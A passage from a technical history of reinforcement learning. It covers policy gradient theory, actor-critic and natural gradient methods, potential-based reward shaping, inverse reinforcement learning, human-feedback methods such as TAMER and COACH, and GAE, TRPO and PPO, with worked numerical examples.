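Baxter and Bartlett trace the log-derivative method to work on simulation in the late 1960s. Sutton and colleagues credit Marbach and Tsitsiklis with first discussing the theorem's formula, in 1998, for tasks that never end and in which the goal is to maximize average reward per step. In that version, d(s) is the long-run share of time spent in s, and values measure reward above the average. Sutton and colleagues extended the result to tasks with a start state and gave a shorter proof.

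### The missing discount factor

The factor γᵗ in the estimate gives late steps very little weight. At γ = 0.99, step 500 has a weight of 0.007. Many programs therefore leave the factor out while still using discounted action values. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. The update fails the same test on mixed second derivatives that shows TD(0) does not follow the gradient of any error function.

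They also constructed a task in which this update leads to the worst possible policy. One parameter sets the probability p of taking the first action in every state, and γ = 0. In the first state, the first action gives a reward of 1 instead of −1. In the second state, the first action lowers the immediate reward by 4 but raises the total of the last two rewards from −98 to 98. The correct discounted gradient includes only the first state and equals 2p(1 − p), so p rises. Without the factor γᵗ, the second state adds −4p(1 − p), so p falls towards zero. The total reward then approaches −99, while the maximum is 99.

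A discount factor of zero is an extreme case. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the same update as an approximation to the undiscounted gradient and shows that its bias is at most proportional to 1 − γ. In practice, γ is usually close to 1, so the bias may be small. But Nota and Thomas reviewed the papers behind eight widely used algorithms and found that only one acknowledged the omission.

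### Compatible function approximation

The theorem requires the true Q^π, which the agent has to estimate. An approximation f_w(s, a) with weights w will usually be wrong somewhere, but Sutton and colleagues found two conditions under which the gradient computed from it is still exact. Below, ψ(s, a) denotes ∇ log π_θ(a|s).

The first condition is that the approximation uses ψ as its features:

f_w(s, a) = w · ψ(s, a)

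Such features are called compatible with the policy. The second condition is that w minimises the squared error between f_w and Q^π, with each state and action weighted by d(s) π_θ(a|s). At the minimum, the derivative of the squared error with respect to w is zero:

Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π_θ(a|s) [ Q^π(s, a) − f_w(s, a) ] ψ(s, a) = 0

Since π_θ ψ = ∇π_θ, the left-hand side is the difference between the policy gradient computed with Q^π and the one computed with f_w. That difference is zero, so the errors in f_w do not change the gradient.

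For example, suppose an agent visits two states equally often and has two actions, each with probability p = ½, under a policy with one parameter shared by both states. The first action is better by 6 in one state and by 2 in the other. The critic's single weight converges to w = 4, so it estimates the advantages as ±2 in both states, when they are ±3 in one and ±1 in the other. The gradient computed from these estimates is 0.25 × 4 = 1, which equals the true gradient, the average of 0.25 × 6 and 0.25 × 2.

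Compatible features average to zero over the policy's actions in every state, so f_w approximates the advantage rather than Q^π. It cannot represent a state's overall value, which the gradient does not need. Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) independently reached the same result and described it geometrically. The gradient depends on Q^π only through its projection onto the space spanned by the components of ψ. A policy with 100 parameters therefore needs a critic with at most 100 weights, however many states there are.

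A compatible critic gives the exact policy gradient only at the best-fitting weights for the current policy, so every change in θ makes the critic slightly out of date. A TD critic with λ below 1 also converges to different weights, as the error bounds in the previous section imply.

### Convergence to a locally optimal policy

Sutton and colleagues used this result to prove that a form of policy iteration converges. Each round fits a compatible critic fully to the current policy, then takes one gradient step. If rewards are bounded, the policy's second derivatives are bounded, and the step sizes shrink to zero but sum to infinity, then ∇J converges to zero. This was the first such proof to allow any differentiable policy, including a neural network. The proof assumes exact averages in every round, so it does not cover an agent that learns from samples.

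Sutton and colleagues describe the limit as locally optimal, which does not rule out a much better policy elsewhere. Suppose an agent makes two choices in a row and goes right with the same probability p each time. Going right twice gives a reward of 2, going left twice gives 1, and any other sequence gives 0. The expected return is 2p² + (1 − p)², which increases with p only when p is above ⅓. Exact gradient steps from p = 0.3 therefore lead to p = 0, where the return is 1 and no small change in p would improve it, although the return at p = 1 is 2.

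The theorem guarantees only that the gradient vanishes, which can also happen at a saddle point. A small gradient is also poor evidence that a policy is good. In the two-action example from the section on REINFORCE, the gradient is p(1 − p), which is as small at p = 0.001 as at p = 0.999. From 2018 on, researchers proved that some policy gradient methods reach a global optimum.

### Two time scales

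Konda and Tsitsiklis proved convergence for an agent that learns from a single stream of experience and updates its actor without waiting for the critic to be fully fitted. In *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, the critic uses TD to estimate action values as a linear function of features that include the compatible ones. After every step, the actor changes θ in proportion to ψ(s, a) times the critic's estimate of Q(s, a). The critic retains what it learned in earlier episodes, whereas REINFORCE estimates each gradient from scratch.

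The actor and critic both keep changing, so neither has a fixed target. The solution is to make the actor's step size η shrink faster than the critic's step size α, so that η/α goes to zero. Both step sizes must also satisfy the standard conditions from the first section. For instance, α = 1/n^0.6 and η = 1/n meet all the requirements, and after a million steps η is only 0.4 per cent of α. The policy is then almost fixed on the critic's timescale, so the convergence proof for linear TD applies. On the actor's slower timescale, the critic has almost finished learning, so the actor's updates follow the gradient apart from an error that fades.

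With a TD(1) critic, the gradient repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero, with probability one. If the parameters θ also stay bounded, it converges to zero. The guarantee is weaker for λ below 1, where the gradient repeatedly falls below any chosen threshold provided that λ is close enough to 1 for that threshold. Konda and Tsitsiklis nevertheless expected smaller values of λ to work better in practice because the critic would have much less variance.

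### The TD error as an estimate of the advantage

A simpler and more common design has a critic that learns only state values. The actor then uses the TD error in place of the advantage:

```
choose initial policy parameters θ and critic weights w
for each episode:
    s ← start state
    I ← 1
    until the episode ends:
        draw action a from π_θ(·|s)
        observe reward r and next state s′
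        δ ← r + γ V_w(s′) − V_w(s)       # V_w(s′) = 0 at the end
        w ← w + α δ x(s)                 # critic: larger steps
        θ ← θ + η I δ ∇ log π_θ(a|s)     # actor: smaller steps
        I ← γ I
        s ← s′
```

The variable I holds the factor γᵗ. If the critic's values are exact, the average TD error after action a in state s is:

E[δ | s, a] = r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′|s, a) V^π(s′) − V^π(s) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) = A^π(s, a)

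In the two-state task with a coin-toss policy, the true values of s₁ and s₂ are 5 and 10. Continuing from s₁ gives δ = 0.8 × 10 − 5 = 3, which is the advantage of that action. In s₂ the TD error is 6 or −6 with equal probability. Its average is zero because s₂ has only one action, and a state's only action has zero advantage.

Now let e(s) = V_w(s) − V^π(s) be the critic's error. The average becomes:

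E[δ | s, a] = A^π(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′|s, a) e(s′) − e(s)

The last term is the same for every action, so it acts as a baseline and does not bias the gradient. The middle term depends on the action and does bias it. Suppose the critic still values s₂ at 0. Continuing then gives δ = −5 and stopping gives δ = −3, so the average update makes stopping more likely, although continuing is better. The average update has the wrong sign whenever the critic values s₂ below 2.5. Further experience corrects the error if the critic stores its values in a table, but some of the error can remain permanently if the critic uses too few features.

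*Incremental Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2008) proves that the average-reward version of this method, again with two time scales, converges to a local maximum of the sum of the average reward and a term that comes from the critic's approximation error. The added term biases the method, but in return each update depends on the randomness of one step instead of a whole episode.

### Baxter and Bartlett's estimator

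Baxter and Bartlett did without a critic. Their algorithm, GPOMDP, estimates the gradient of the average reward from one unbroken run, and the agent needs only an observation o at each step, not the full state. It keeps a trace z of recent choices and a running average Δ of rewards multiplied by the trace:

z ← β z + ∇ log π_θ(a|o)

Δ ← Δ + (r z − Δ)/t

The method credits each reward to the actions that came before it, with less credit for those further back. It stores only two numbers per policy parameter. For a fixed policy, the estimate Δ converges with probability one to an approximate gradient, which approaches the true gradient as β approaches 1. The bias is small if 1/(1 − β) is large compared with the time the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting state. But the variance grows in proportion to 1/(1 − β)², so raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 can multiply it by 100.

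### The natural policy gradient

The ordinary gradient depends on how the programmer writes the policy down. If the programmer replaces θ with 10u, the gradient with respect to u is ten times as large, and each unit of u moves θ by 10, so the same step size changes the policy 100 times as much. Kakade (2001), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, proposed measuring the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities.

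The measure uses the Fisher information matrix, averaged over the states that the policy visits:

F(θ) = E[ ψ(s, a) ψ(s, a)ᵀ ]

ΔθᵀF Δθ measures how far the policy's probabilities move for a small change Δθ. Among all steps of the same size by this measure, a step in the direction of the natural gradient, F⁻¹∇J, raises J most.

In the two-action example, the better action pays 1, the worse one pays 0, and p = sigmoid(θ) is the probability of the better one. Then F = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). The ordinary gradient is also p(1 − p), so the natural gradient is 1 at every p. The table gives the increase in p from one exact update with a step size of 0.1:

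| p | Ordinary gradient | Increase in p, ordinary | Increase in p, natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0062 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.00081 | 0.0094 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0000098 | 0.0010 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0000001 | 0.00011 |

Near p = 0, the ordinary method is slow because the gradient is small and a given change in θ barely changes p. Going from p = 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 10,100 ordinary updates but only 70 natural ones.

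These gradients are exact, however. An agent that learns from samples tries the better action only about once in a thousand trials when p = 0.001. Its natural gradient estimate is about 1,000 on that trial and 0 on the rest. The estimates still average 1, but a single update of 0.1 × 1,000 takes p from almost 0 to almost 1. The natural gradient corrects the size of the average step, but the agent still has to learn from rare trials of the better action.

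Kakade also found that the best-fitting weights w of a compatible critic satisfy F w = ∇J, so w is itself the natural gradient. An actor-critic method can therefore add a multiple of w to θ without inverting a matrix. In the earlier example with two states and one parameter, F is 0.25 and ∇J is 1, so w is 4, the same weight obtained by fitting the critic. For policies that choose actions by a softmax of linear scores, a very large step along w leads to the greedy policy for that critic, while a small step moves towards that policy without a sudden switch.

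Kakade tested the natural gradient on a task with two states, where staying in the first gives a reward of 1, staying in the second gives 2, and moving between them gives nothing. The agent began by spending 80 per cent of its time in the first state. The ordinary gradient weights each state by the time spent there, so the agent learned to stay in the first state faster than in the second. Its share of time in the second state then fell to about 10⁻⁷, and the average reward stayed near 1 for a very long time. With the natural gradient, the agent reached the best policy about ten million times sooner. Kakade computed both gradients exactly, and noted that such rare visits would be disastrous for methods that rely on samples.

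Tetris was a harder test. Greedy policy iteration with linear features improved quickly and then got much worse, which Kakade could not explain. The natural gradient improved somewhat more slowly but did not deteriorate afterwards. The ordinary gradient did poorly, although on a smaller board it eventually reached the same score as the natural gradient. Trust-region methods later used Kakade's measure of policy change to set an explicit limit on each update.

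## Rewards that are shaped, inferred or given by people, 1999 to 2017

The methods described so far take the reward as given, but programmers often add to it because an agent rewarded only at a distant goal learns nothing until it happens to get there. For other tasks, nobody can write down a reward, but someone can demonstrate the task or rate attempts at it. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers worked out which additions to a reward are safe, how to infer a reward from behaviour, and how an agent should interpret a person's ratings.

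### A bonus that rewards going in circles

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide learning. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, collecting the extra reward on every lap.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a smaller example with four states in a row and a goal at the right-hand end. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and γ = 1. Suppose a programmer adds a bonus of 3 for each step to the right. A step right followed by a step left then earns −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat this forever without going to the goal. If the programmer also subtracts 3 for each step left, the round trip earns −2, its total without the bonus.

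### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The programmer chooses a potential Φ(s) for every state, with Φ = 0 at the end of an episode, and adds the following bonus to each reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that visits s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses telescope:

Σ_t γᵗ [ γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) ] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) = −Φ(s₀)

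Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, and the last one is zero. If the task never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) still shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The bonuses therefore change the return by −Φ(s₀), regardless of what the agent does. Averaging over episodes gives, for every policy π:

Q^π_shaped(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s)

V^π_shaped(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s)

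The advantage is the difference between the action value and the state value, so it does not change. The best action in each state and the optimal policies also stay the same. Near-optimal policies remain near-optimal because the gap between any two policies' values does not change.

In the two-state task from the first section, with γ = 0.8 and a coin-toss policy, stopping in s₁ is worth 2 and continuing to s₂ is worth 8. If s₁ has potential 2 and s₂ has potential 5, the shaped reward is 2 − 2 = 0 for stopping and 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2 for continuing. The value of s₂ falls from 10 to 5, so continuing is worth 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6. Both action values fall by 2, so the advantages are still −3 and +3.

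The condition on the end of the episode is easy to overlook. If the programmer gives a potential of 10 to the ending that follows stopping and zero to everything else, stopping is worth 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10. That is more than continuing is worth, so the agent learns the wrong policy.

For policy gradient methods, shaping acts as a baseline because it subtracts Φ(s_t), which does not depend on the action, from the return that follows time t. A REINFORCE agent that credits each action only with the rewards that follow it therefore gets the same average gradient with or without shaping, though the variance may differ.

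Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: a bonus of any other form changes the optimal policy in some task. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the proof makes a strong assumption about the possible transitions, and that Jenner and colleagues weakened this assumption in 2022. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular task. In the two-state task, for instance, adding 1 to the reward for continuing would only reinforce the best choice.

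### Shaping as a choice of starting values

The theorem leaves the choice of potential Φ open. Setting Φ to the optimal values V∗ would make every shaped optimal value zero, so approximating V∗ is a natural approach. In one of Ng and colleagues' grid worlds, each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction at least 80 per cent of the time. They estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8.

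Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learning agent with a table can get the same effect without any bonus. Suppose one agent receives the bonus and starts with the table Q₀. Another receives no bonus and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If the first agent's table is now Q and the second's is Q + Φ, their TD errors after the same experience are:

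With the bonus: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

Without it: r + γ max_b [ Q(s′, b) + Φ(s′) ] − [ Q(s, a) + Φ(s) ]

Φ(s′) is the same for every action b, so it can be moved outside the maximum, and the two errors are equal. Both agents therefore make the same update, and their tables still differ by exactly Φ. Greedy, ε-greedy and softmax policies depend only on differences between action values in the same state, so the agents also choose actions with the same probabilities. The result extends to Sarsa and other TD methods, including versions with eligibility traces.

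This equivalence also shows how a bonus that leaves the optimal policy unchanged can still slow learning, because a badly chosen potential has the same effect as badly chosen starting values. When an agent has to find a goal, starting values below the true ones can make the time to the first success grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic tasks, starting values that are too high keep this growth polynomial. Shaping may still be useful when the states are continuous, or when the agent's own features cannot represent the potential.

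### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning takes observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) proposed using it to copy skilled behaviour and to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

Suppose the reward R(s) depends only on the state, and relabel the actions so that the observed policy always takes action 1. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action 1, and P_a the matrix under another action a. The Bellman equation gives the policy's values as V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. The policy is optimal if no other first action leads to a better average next value, so that P₁V ≥ P_aV in every state. Substituting for V gives:

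(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a

This condition is linear in R, so if two rewards satisfy it, their sum and any positive multiple of either also satisfy it. Any constant reward, including the all-zero reward, satisfies the condition because it makes every policy equally good.

For example, suppose there are two states, A and B. From either one, the agent can go to A or B, and the demonstrator always goes to B. The condition reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). The values (0, 0), (0, 1) and (−100, 5) for (R(A), R(B)) all satisfy it, so we can't tell from the demonstrations whether the demonstrator doesn't care, slightly prefers B or strongly prefers B.

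### Choosing among the candidates

Ng and Russell chose among the remaining rewards by preferring large margins. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) restates their linear program, which maximises the gap between the observed action and the next best one, summed over states, minus a penalty λ Σ_s |R(s)| (this λ is unrelated to the trace parameter). The program also limits the size of each reward to R_max.

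In the example with A and B, the program maximises 2[R(B) − R(A)] − λ[|R(A)| + |R(B)|]. If λ is below 2, the solution is R(B) = R_max and R(A) = −R_max. If λ is above 2, both rewards are zero. The demonstrations are the same in both cases, so the programmer's choice of λ and R_max determines the result.

The program also needs the transition probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio proved that if the agent has to estimate them, a related method needs a number of samples that grows roughly as n² log(nk)/β² for n states and k actions. Here β measures the margin by which some reward of fixed size can make the observed policy strictly optimal. As that margin shrinks to zero, the number of samples grows without limit.

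Apprenticeship learning, a maximum-margin method from 2004, trains a policy to match the demonstrator's performance without necessarily finding the true reward. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so a policy's return is the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals. Each round finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy trained so far by the widest margin, then trains a new policy on the reward those weights define. Once no weights give the demonstrator a clear lead, some mixture of the trained policies does about as well as the demonstrator under any weights of limited size, including the true ones.

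Maximum-entropy methods assume that the demonstrator chooses better actions more often but not always. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call one version the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning. Its model of the demonstrator is:

π(a|s) = exp(β Q_soft(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q_soft(s, b))

In this formula, β sets how consistently the demonstrator picks better actions. Q_soft satisfies a Bellman equation in which (1/β) log Σ_b exp(β Q_soft(s′, b)) replaces the maximum over actions. The method adjusts the reward to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is proportional to the demonstrator's feature totals minus those of the model's policy.

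The all-zero reward no longer fits every demonstration, because it predicts random choices. If the demonstrator goes to B 90 per cent of the time and γ = 0.9, then βγ[R(B) − R(A)] equals log 9 in this model. The difference in reward is therefore 2.44 at β = 1 and 1.22 at β = 2, so the size of the inferred preference depends on how reliable we assume the demonstrator is. Adding the same number to both rewards still doesn't change the predicted choices.

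The apprenticeship and maximum-entropy methods both run reinforcement learning inside a loop, because they train a policy for each candidate reward. If training a policy takes an hour, trying 200 rewards takes 200 hours. If reinforcement learning finds only a local optimum, the search may also reject a good reward because the policy trained on it was poor.

### What different kinds of data can identify

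More data of the same kind cannot always identify the right reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains with unlimited data. They allowed the reward to depend on the state, the action and the next state. The table lists some of their results. "Noisy" means the probability of preferring one option over another is a sigmoid of β times the difference in their returns.

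| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| A maximum-entropy policy | potential shaping; moving reward between possible next states without changing its average |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state; rewards the agent can never reach |
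| Noisy comparisons of any two fragments of behaviour | rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noise-free comparisons of fragments | at least rescaling all rewards, and rewards for impossible transitions |

Demonstrations cannot distinguish between two rewards that differ only by potential shaping. The shaping leaves every advantage unchanged, so both rewards lead to the same predicted demonstrations, even if their values differ at nearly every step.

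Comparisons can be more informative when people make mistakes. If someone prefers one episode to another 73 per cent of the time, the model with β = 1 implies that the episodes' returns differ by 1. If the person never errs, the comparisons reveal only the order of the returns. Suppose three one-step episodes have returns 0, 1 and x, and the comparisons show only that x is the largest. An agent choosing between a certain return of 1 and an even chance of 0 or x does better on average to gamble if x is 3 but not if x is 1.5, and the comparisons would be the same in both cases. Errors help only if they follow the assumed formula, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real demonstrators and raters rarely match such models exactly.

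Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent uses the reward to find an optimal policy in the same environment, but it can matter a lot elsewhere. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 in both cases. A learned reward of 101 for X and −99 for Y has the same average and fits the demonstrations equally well. If the agent moves to an environment where X follows 60 per cent of the time, the action's average learned reward becomes 21 instead of 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward that fits the training environment perfectly can have any average wherever the transition probabilities have changed. This problem disappears if the reward cannot depend on the next state.

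Data from several settings can remove some of the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed that demonstrations from a maximum-entropy demonstrator under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. Changing the discount factor helps because adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward leaves behaviour unchanged only if the demonstrator discounts by that same γ.

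### TAMER: ratings as judgements of long-run value

Some tasks are too hard for people to demonstrate but easy for them to judge. An agent can learn from these judgments by treating a person's ratings as rewards and maximising their discounted sum, but this may create the same problem as the bicycle bonus if the trainer praises each good move.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argued that a person who rates an action has already considered its long-term effects. Their method, TAMER, therefore learns to predict the rating H(s, a) and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. This is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0, which turns the task into supervised learning. After a rating h, the agent changes its prediction in proportion to h minus the predicted rating. If the person gives no rating, the prediction stays the same,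 since the person may have stopped paying attention. When actions come too quickly for people to rate each one, TAMER spreads the rating over recent actions according to how long people typically take to react.

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Tetris with nine trainers and on Mountain Car with 19. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb out. The trainers gave positive and negative ratings with two keys. They knew nothing about the learning algorithm, and at least a quarter of those on each task could not program.

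Each Tetris trainer practised on two agents before training a third, and Knox and Stone reported results from the third. By their third game, these agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone's own Sarsa(λ) agent reached only about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games. Methods that search directly for a good policy cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games. Most trainers stopped rating the agent by the end of the fifth game because they thought it would not improve further.

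In Mountain Car, each trainer taught three agents for 20 episodes apiece, the first as practice. Knox and Stone compared the other two with two Sarsa(λ) agents, one tuned for total reward over three episodes and the other over 20. On average, the TAMER agents consistently beat the Sarsa(λ) agent tuned over three episodes. They beat the one tuned over 20 for about five episodes, then performed about as well as it did. Agents taught by the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the Sarsa(λ) agent tuned over 20. Human ratings thus greatly reduced the experience needed early on, but the trainer's judgement limited the quality of the final policy.

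### COACH: ratings that depend on the learner

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, which would make H change during training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares, and rated every step on a scale from −50 to 50.

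The dog's behaviour was in fact fixed in advance. In the third and last episode it always took the same route, which avoided the forbidden squares but was longer than necessary. In the first two episodes it behaved worse, the same or better, depending on the group. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the ratings of the first step in the last episode:

| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
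|---|---|---|
| Worse | 9.8 | 24 |
| The same | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Better | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step's average rating was positive when the step was an improvement and negative otherwise. The first group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that the advantage is a good model of human ratings. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The middle action's advantage is about +1 when the agent nearly always takes the worst action, and about −1 once the agent has learned to take the best one. A trainer who rates by advantage would therefore reward the middle action at first and punish it later.

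The dog experiment is better evidence for the general claim that ratings depend on the learner's policy than for this specific model. An action that the agent always takes has an advantage of zero, so the group that saw no change should have given ratings near zero, but their mean rating was −18.3, the lowest of the three groups. Those participants may have judged the dog against the route they wanted as well as against its past behaviour.

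Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the person's rating f in place of the critic's TD error:

Δθ = α f ∇ log π_θ(a|s)

If the trainer's ratings equal the advantage on average, COACH's update follows the policy gradient, and the convergence results for policy gradient methods apply. But the trainer can't see the agent's action probabilities, and so has to judge the advantage from its behaviour. COACH also uses eligibility traces and allows for a trainer reaction time of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds.

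MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH, TAMER and Q-learning on an 8 × 5 grid with simulated ratings, running each combination 99 times. They used three kinds of feedback, each of which suits one of the algorithms:

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for reaching the goal, penalties for bad squares | learned well | could fail to learn | poor without traces, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
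| Praise for every correct action | performed badly | best | slightly worse than TAMER |
| The exact advantage | still failed in 14% of runs after 100 episodes | never improved in 29% of runs | best |

Like the bicycle agent, the Q-learning agent trained with praise failed because it could earn more reward by never finishing. The shortest safe route takes nine steps and earns about 13. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, alternating forever between a correct step worth 1 and a step back worth 0 earns about 50.

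The results show that performance depends heavily on matching the algorithm to the feedback, but they do not show which kind of feedback people give. The comparison may also be unfair to TAMER. MacGlashan and colleagues describe their simplified version of it as adding each rating to the prediction, whereas the original moves the prediction towards the rating.

They also trained a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three of them but failed on the two that required combining simpler skills. One of the paper's authors did the training, so the test does not show how well other people would train the robot.

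The robot experiment also exposed a weakness in TAMER. After the trainer gave many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, TAMER predicted a high rating for staying. A single, weaker reward then lowered that prediction below the one for moving forward, so the robot started to move just after the trainer had praised it for staying. COACH avoids this because any positive rating makes the action more likely.

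The same property is a risk if trainers praise every action that is good enough. COACH then behaves like REINFORCE without a baseline. Williams showed that this version of REINFORCE can settle on the worse of two actions when all rewards are positive. COACH therefore needs trainers who stop praising an action once the agent can do better.

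## Policy gradients on learned reward models, 2015 to 2026

A COACH trainer has to watch the agent the whole time it learns, which is impractical if the agent needs thousands of hours of experience. The alternative is to fit a reward model to a limited number of human judgements and use a policy gradient method to maximise the model's scores. This became practical for complex tasks between 2015 and 2017, once researchers could train neural-network actors and critics fairly reliably. Chatbot developers later adopted the same procedure.

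### Generalised advantage estimation

The one-step TD error gives the actor a biased signal when the critic is inaccurate. The observed return minus the critic's value avoids that bias but varies a lot from one episode to the next. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) analysed a compromise between the two, whose formula had already appeared in papers from 1998 and 2009.

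Let V be the critic's estimate and δ_t = r_{t+1} + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) the TD error at time t. When k successive TD errors are added with discounting, the values in between cancel:

Â_t^(k) = δ_t + γδ_{t+1} + … + γ^{k−1}δ_{t+k−1} = r_{t+1} + … + γ^{k−1}r_{t+k} + γ^k V(s_{t+k}) − V(s_t)

This estimate uses k real rewards before it falls back on the critic. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) averages the estimates for every k, with weights (1 − λ)λ^{k−1} that add up to 1. The error δ_{t+l} appears in every estimate with k > l, always multiplied by γ^l, and the weights of those estimates add up to λ^l. The average is therefore:

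Â_t = Σ_{l≥0} (γλ)^l δ_{t+l}

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) applies TD(λ) to advantages. In TD(λ), a state's eligibility trace fades by a factor of γλ per step, so a visit at time t changes that state's value estimate by a total of α times the sum of the TD errors from t onward, each weighted by γλ raised to the number of steps since t. GAE uses the same sum to estimate the advantage of the action taken at time t.

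At λ = 0, the advantage estimate is the one-step TD error δ_t. At λ = 1, the later values cancel, leaving G_t − V(s_t), the return minus the critic's value. The critic is then only a baseline, so its errors add variance but no bias.

The two-state task shows the difference. With a coin-toss policy and the faulty critic from the section on actor-critic methods, which values s₂ at 0 instead of 10, the average GAE estimates in s₁ are:

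| λ | Stop | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −5 |
| 0.5 | −3 | −1.17 |
| 0.9 | −3 | 2.08 |
| 1 (true advantages) | −3 | 3 |

The average update favours continuing once λ exceeds about 0.26, even though the critic is still wrong. But a higher λ also brings in more of the randomness of later steps.

Discounting also reduces variance, but it adds bias if the real aim is to maximise the undiscounted sum of rewards. A γ below 1 biases the gradient even with a perfect critic, whereas a λ below 1 biases it only if the critic is inaccurate. This probably explains why Schulman and colleagues got their best results with λ well below γ. Their simulated robots learned to run after the equivalent of one to two weeks of experience.

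### Limiting each change to the policy

A gradient is reliable only for small changes. After a large step, the policy may visit states where the old advantage estimates are useless, and a ruined policy then collects poor data for the next update. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, derived a bound on this damage. Let L(π′) be the return that a new policy π′ would get if it visited states as often as the old policy π does. The agent can estimate L from data it already has. The true return satisfies:

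J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C max_s KL(π(·|s) ‖ π′(·|s)), where C = 4 A_max γ/(1 − γ)²

Here A_max is the largest absolute advantage, and KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they differ more. The right-hand side equals J(π) when π′ = π, so a policy that maximises it cannot be worse than π.

The guarantee is far too conservative to use directly. At γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, C is 39,600. A KL divergence of 0.01 in one state then gives a penalty of 396, although L can rise by at most 100. The practical algorithm, TRPO, instead maximises L subject to a fixed limit on the KL divergence averaged over the visited states. The guarantee does not cover this version, but its policies usually improved steadily in experiments. For small steps, the KL divergence is half of Kakade's measure ΔθᵀFΔθ, so TRPO roughly takes a natural gradient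 step of fixed size.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced as a simpler alternative, takes several gradient steps on each batch of data. Let ρ = π_θ(a|s)/π_old(a|s) be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. PPO maximises the average of:

min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2. Suppose the old policy took an action with probability 0.5 and its advantage was positive. The objective rises with the action's probability up to 0.6 and is flat after that, so this sample stops pushing the probability up. If the advantage was negative, the sample stops pushing the probability down at 0.4. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, a sample with positive advantage still pushes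 the probability back up if it has fallen to 0.3. Other samples can move the same probability past 0.6 or 0.4, so clipping is not a hard limit.

On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO with clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74. The version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39 because it did extremely badly on one task.

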